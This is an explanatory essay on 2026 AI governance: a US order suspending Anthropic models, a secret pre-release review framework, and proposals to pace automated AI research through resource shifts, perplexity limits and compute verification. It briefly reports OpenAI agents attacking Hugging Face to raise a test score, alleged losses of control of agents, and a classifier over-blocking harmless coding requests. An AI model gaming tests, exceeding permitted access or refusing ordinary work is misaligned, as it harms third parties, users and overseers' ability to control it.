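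Foreign users also learned that an American official could cut them off without notice. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban also applied to foreign AI safety institutes, including Britain's, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release and was one of the teams that knew them best.

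Some effects outlasted the ban. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Users lose some privacy, but the change could help the company obey a future order without cutting off access for everyone.

The government gained a stronger safeguard and a promise of closer cooperation. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, share information about attacks on its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government testing. A Commerce Department spokesman argued that officials had protected national security in just two weeks without giving up America's lead in AI. But Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers, and if its own tests were right, the new classifier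 blocked only help that attackers could get elsewhere, which would have fallen below the lower bound in the old computer controls.

Officials may have had secret evidence that the models were more dangerous than Anthropic believed. They also showed every developer that they were willing to act, which may have been the government's main gain. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process for reviewing models.

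The order did little about the speed of AI research. Anthropic's American staff could still use both models to build the next ones.

### An unpublished trigger compared with an if-then rule

Anthropic could not have known what would trigger the order. The government had reportedly approved Fable before its release, and the company had said at launch that no model's safeguards were likely to be perfect. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if the government treated every narrow weakness this way, no leading developer could release a new model.

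Companies also have less reason to prepare if the government doesn't publish what would trigger a shutdown. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and a shutdown costs $500 million. If the government publishes a rule that it will shut down any model without the safeguard, a company will pay for it. If the rule is secret, the company has to guess, and it might expect the safeguard to lower the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 15%. That would save it $25 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would be cheaper to go without.

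People who find weaknesses may also become more cautious about reporting them. Amazon's researchers found one, and within days the company's partner had lost its two newest products. Another researcher might tell only the developer or delay telling anyone. A published rule would at least help researchers judge whether a report was likely to cause a shutdown.

Secrecy makes it easier to suspect officials of favouritism. The Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. A published standard would have made it easier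 to tell whether officials were treating the two companies alike.

Officials have some good reasons to keep a trigger flexible or secret. A company might train a model to score just below a published limit, and an enemy could learn from detailed published tests which attacks the government fears most. A published limit can also measure the wrong thing. The 2025 rule covered the export of weights, so it would not have applied to people using Fable over the internet.

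Anthropic's own proposal, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, would score each weakness on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps with one narrow task | It helps with many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
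| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known online |

By Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score low on the first two criteria. A company under investigation shouldn't be the only one to score it, but a government laboratory could use the same criteria. The bigger gap is that the proposal says little about what should happen after a weakness is scored. Anthropic says it would begin countermeasures at once for the most severe weaknesses, but it doesn't give a score at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should step in.

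### Voluntary review before release

The government was already building a more regular system when it sent the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to let it test their models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber skills and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help it choose those partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licences or approvals.

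The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that could automate AI research but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, and the NSA reportedly uses Mythos in its own operations against adversaries. The agency therefore has a reason to want the skill it is supposed to judge, much as the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the reactors it regulated. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

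On 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. The review is officially voluntary, but after the action against Anthropic, a developer that declined to take part would run an obvious risk.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it three days later at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the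 art" and left out open models. Open models most need checking before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Officials may have left them out because they thought the models were too far behind to matter, or because they thought they couldn't control them.

The companies in the process can now learn at least some of the rules, which is an improvement on June. But smaller developers can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen, and the public can't check whether officials apply it evenly. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The limit in the old computer controls was published, so congressional auditors could compare it with what shops were selling.

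The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It isn't clear whether it had done so by December. OpenAI had told the White House about Astra's cyber skills in August, but because the threshold was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra had crossed it or what the government would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead without asking.

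## Can AI development be slowed without giving up its benefits?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement about the speed of AI research, which the government's June order had hardly affected. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, usually by agreement among developers or states.

The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

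SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the letter on the first day, 28 July. They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August. Some signers were directing the research they wanted a way to slow, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

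The statement rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to pace it is a good response. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that the signers gave no specific evidence for any of them. They also didn't say which research to limit, at what level of danger, or who would decide. That vagueness probably helped the statement attract so many signatures, since a chief executive and a safety researcher could sign it with different policies in mind.

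### Moving resources instead of stopping

IFP turned the idea into a two-step plan. First, the government and the companies would work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. IFP's illustrative examples are a certain rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, and a series of incidents with misaligned models that together do a certain amount of harm.

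Companies would get incentives to move computing power and staff away from research once it crossed a threshold. They could use these resources to serve existing models to more customers or develop applications like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They could also work on making further automation safer, by improving alignment and monitoring or by strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and disease.

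Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The aim is to avoid jumps as large as the one to Mythos every week or every day. IFP doesn't think automated research has yet reached the point where companies should start moving resources. It wants CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to write guidelines in advance, including on how to move resources without ruining the companies.

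IFP also gives five criteria for choosing policies in the meantime. The table lists each criterion with an example of a policy that would probably fail it. Only the ban on data centres is IFP's own example.

| Criterion | A policy that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| Target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | A ban on new data centres, which would also prevent harmless uses |
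| Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible | The June order, which took Fable away from everyone |
| Cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the danger proves small | An immediate halt to all automated research |
| Don't systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries | A pause that only the most careful company observes |
| Don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | A licensing office that only the largest companies can satisfy |

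Most of IFP's 23 recommendations meet these criteria easily because they are preparations, such as better reporting by companies and more staff for CAISI. The second step of the plan is harder to judge because it works only if somebody can distinguish the risky research from the work meant to replace it.

### Can anyone separate the uses?

A data centre's electricity use can help an inspector tell whether it is training a large model or running a finished one, which is known as inference. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which causes large peaks in power use. Inference usually draws less power, and more evenly.

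But an automated researcher is also a finished model in use. Power meter readings for an agent designing a new training method could look much like those for one doing a customer's accounts. A company could move computing power from training to inference and use all of it to run more automated researchers. The inspector would also need records of who was using the model and for what.

Safety research is even harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but also a more useful researcher. IFP says that a rule allowing a company to use reinforcement learning only to improve alignment may be impossible to verify, even in principle.

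Wider use can also speed research up again, because sales pay for chips. Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing power for development and 40 for customers. After crossing a threshold, it moves 20 units to customers, leaving 40 for development. If the extra sales let it expand from 100 units to 150 the next year, and it still uses 40% for development, development is back at 60 units. A rule limiting the share used for development would have delayed the company by a year. A limit on the total used for development would last longer, and it would also prevent the kind of shift between models that OpenAI reported in August.

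The benefits of AI are easiest to separate from faster AI research when the tools are specialised. A program that predicts protein shapes can't run an AI laboratory, so moving staff to build more programs like it benefits people with little risk of speeding up AI research. Giving more people access to a general coding agent is riskier, because some of the customers may be AI developers.

### A limit based on perplexity

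OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting the models themselves. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would adopt the same limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a particular milestone.

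Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026) quotes these principles and calls the article a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint would be fair if developers could raise a limit whenever they reached it, but weaker if they had to agree on the monitoring milestone beforehand.

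Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, usually a word or part of one. It gives each possible fragment a probability. Suppose a model gave the three fragments that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Turned upside down, these are 2, 4 and 8. Their product is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. For *n* fragments with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula, which Lambert gives in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, is

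*perplexity* = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss.

OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss, or prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the next new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that these could include breakthroughs in AI training methods, made partly by AI, as early as 2027. A limit set at a loss just above 0.70 would therefore stop developers shortly before they reached one of the abilities they most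 want.

Perplexity has two advantages as a threshold. A developer can measure it before giving the model any research to do, so it provides an earlier signal than a change in the speed of progress. It also reflects both better training methods and bigger training runs, whereas the Biden administration's threshold of 10^26 operations measured only computation. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

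Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) also found, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that a limit could arrive sooner than the older data suggested. They calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the acceleration is real but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, and that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of text for the test.

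### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table shows four OpenAI models from Kaplan's reply, with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, as reported in oaoage's Japanese news item *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

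| Model | Loss after pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

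These figures also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Measured by loss, OpenAI's progress since February has been about seven times as fast as before, more than the fivefold speedup in its definition of the Critical level for self-improvement. But that definition's example of a generation of progress is the step from o1 to o3, which hardly changed the loss.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change a model's perplexity without changing what it can do, for example by splitting words differently. If a model treats a word as one fragment and gives it a probability of 1/9, the perplexity is 9. If it splits the same word into two fragments and gives each a probability of 1/3, the perplexity is 3, although the prediction is just as good. Testers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character, but some tricks are harder to correct for. A model that never writes the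 letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) also proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be an unsuitable guide for choosing between models.

Kaplan worries most about the third drawback. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The summer's break-in suggests why. Reinforcement learning trains models to get high scores, and Axios reported that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Lorica adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, and might then make a sudden jump when the limit rose. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining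 Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods.

Kaplan would track a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures, especially the last, are more closely tied to the danger than perplexity is, but estimates of the speedup can be imprecise, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows. Developers would also have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and help outside evaluators audit developers. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is still preliminary and that no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

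### How much progress would a cap leave?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, tried to estimate how fast models would keep improving under a perplexity limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because anyone can download these models, he could measure their perplexity himself, using text written after the developers had collected their training data.

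He then fitted a simple equation:

*ability* = *a* + *b* × *loss* + *c* × *release date*

Here *ability* is a model's score on Epoch AI's index, and *c* is how much more later models score at the same loss. Ivanov found that *c* was 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have been possible without lower perplexity.

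If this held for the leading companies, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. Over two years, models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov thinks this slowdown might still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to closed models, and it could be too low or too high. Developers trained these 19 models without a cap. Under a cap, companies would move money and staff to reinforcement learning, and progress there would probably speed up. GPT-4o and o3 came out about a year apart and differ by 22 points at nearly equal loss, more than three times Ivanov's yearly figure, although the two indexes aren't strictly comparable. On the other hand, some open-weight developers improve their models by training them on the answers of stronger closed models, and they would have less to copy if a cap slowed those models.

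### Checking a shared limit

The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check the limits. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this was a real competitive setback. Rivals asked to accept a similar setback would want to know that everyone else was accepting it too.

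Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. One possible solution is to test every model on the same new text and correct for how each one splits words, as Ivanov did. His results for code and for ordinary web pages agreed closely. An independent laboratory could do this for closed models if companies let it run them right after pretraining, though it would still depend on the companies to provide their best models.

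Checking how companies use their chips would give an inspector a way to notice a model that nobody had declared. IFP describes four methods.

| Method | What an inspector could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters in data centres | Whether the chips are probably training or running models | A company may be able to disguise one as the other |
| Secure records made by the chips | Facts about the code that ran | Today's chips can do this only in a limited way |
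| Running a small sample of jobs again | Whether the jobs match what the company declared | The result doesn't show what a job was for |
| An AI inspector that reads private records and then forgets them | Whether the company broke the agreement | The company may find a way to trick it |

Even a small sample can catch a large violation. If inspectors repeat one job in a hundred, chosen at random, and a company runs 300 forbidden jobs, the chance that the inspectors miss every one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors can't sample jobs from a data centre they don't know about, so intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones.

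None of these methods is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. IFP proposes a public-private consortium to build test equipment and a demonstration data centre, and to run a contest in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements without being caught, or for catching others. To make an international agreement reliable today, governments would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

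Limits on AI development are easier to enforce inside one country, because courts can punish a company that breaks the rules. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing. But a limit enforced only in America would put American developers at a disadvantage.

### Incumbents, China and cures

A ceiling on AI ability would hold the leading companies back first and let others catch up, at least as far as the ceiling, though a common suspicion is that the leaders want limits to protect their position. The bigger risk is that they would write the rules. Large companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones can, and they might prefer rules that open-weight developers can't meet. Shortly before "Pacing the Frontier", supporters of open-weight models had published a letter arguing that building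 on existing technology has long driven innovation. Anthropic, which did not sign their letter, answered that it had never advocated banning such models, Willison reports.

IFP would limit only the riskiest research, and it opposes any regulator likely to concentrate power in a few companies. It also argues that unlimited automation could concentrate power, because a company's staff might have far better models than anyone outside. Moving computing power from internal research to customers would narrow that gap. This is a good reply to people who worry about concentration, but it works better for IFP's plan than for a perplexity limit, which doesn't require a company to share anything.

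The objection about China is harder to answer. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, China would catch up in 16 months. If the lead were two years, catching up would take four years. In practice it would probably take somewhat longer, since part of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers.

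IFP proposes lengthening the US lead over China first, then using some of it for safety. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against copying, could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. That would mean reversing the recent approvals of chip sales to China. IFP also wants the US and Chinese governments to begin work on shared guidelines and methods of verification. Chinese officials may be reluctant to discuss mutual restraint with a country that is trying to cut off their chips, though the controls would also give the United States something to offer. IFP notes that Washington and Moscow verified nuclear agreements while competing in almost everything else, and that US and Chinese developers signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

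Delaying better AI could also mean more deaths if that AI would lead to new cures. IFP accepts that advanced AI could produce them and that nobody should slow it lightly, but argues that chips and researchers taken off automated AI research could go to medical applications instead. That would help with diseases that existing AI is good enough to work on, but patients whose cures depend on a model nobody has built yet would still have to wait. Whether delay is justified in their case depends on how much danger it removes, as in the economists' models of growth and risk.

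### A harder stop, or none

Some people want to stop much more than automated research. Several US senators have proposed national moratoria on new data centres, fourteen states are considering their own, and New York has paused permits for the largest. In a Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Opponents have many reasons, including electricity prices, but a moratorium would also slow AI. IFP objects that a moratorium would prevent people from using AI to solve other problems, and warns that opposition to data centres could give America's rivals an advantage.

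A moratorium on new data centers is easier to verify than pacing, because anyone can see whether a company is constructing a building the size of several football fields. More selective limits generally preserve more of the benefit but require inspectors to know more. People who doubt that inspectors will ever know enough can reasonably argue for a cruder rule. But a ban on new data centers would still let companies run automated researchers in their existing ones.

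Others see no need for any limit, because they doubt that automating AI research will speed it up much. IFP allows that they may be right. In that case, its plan would restrict developers little, because a threshold based on acceleration would never apply. A perplexity limit would be more restrictive. It would stop a developer at the same loss whether or not progress had sped up, so companies would have to wait for better monitoring even if the feared acceleration never came.
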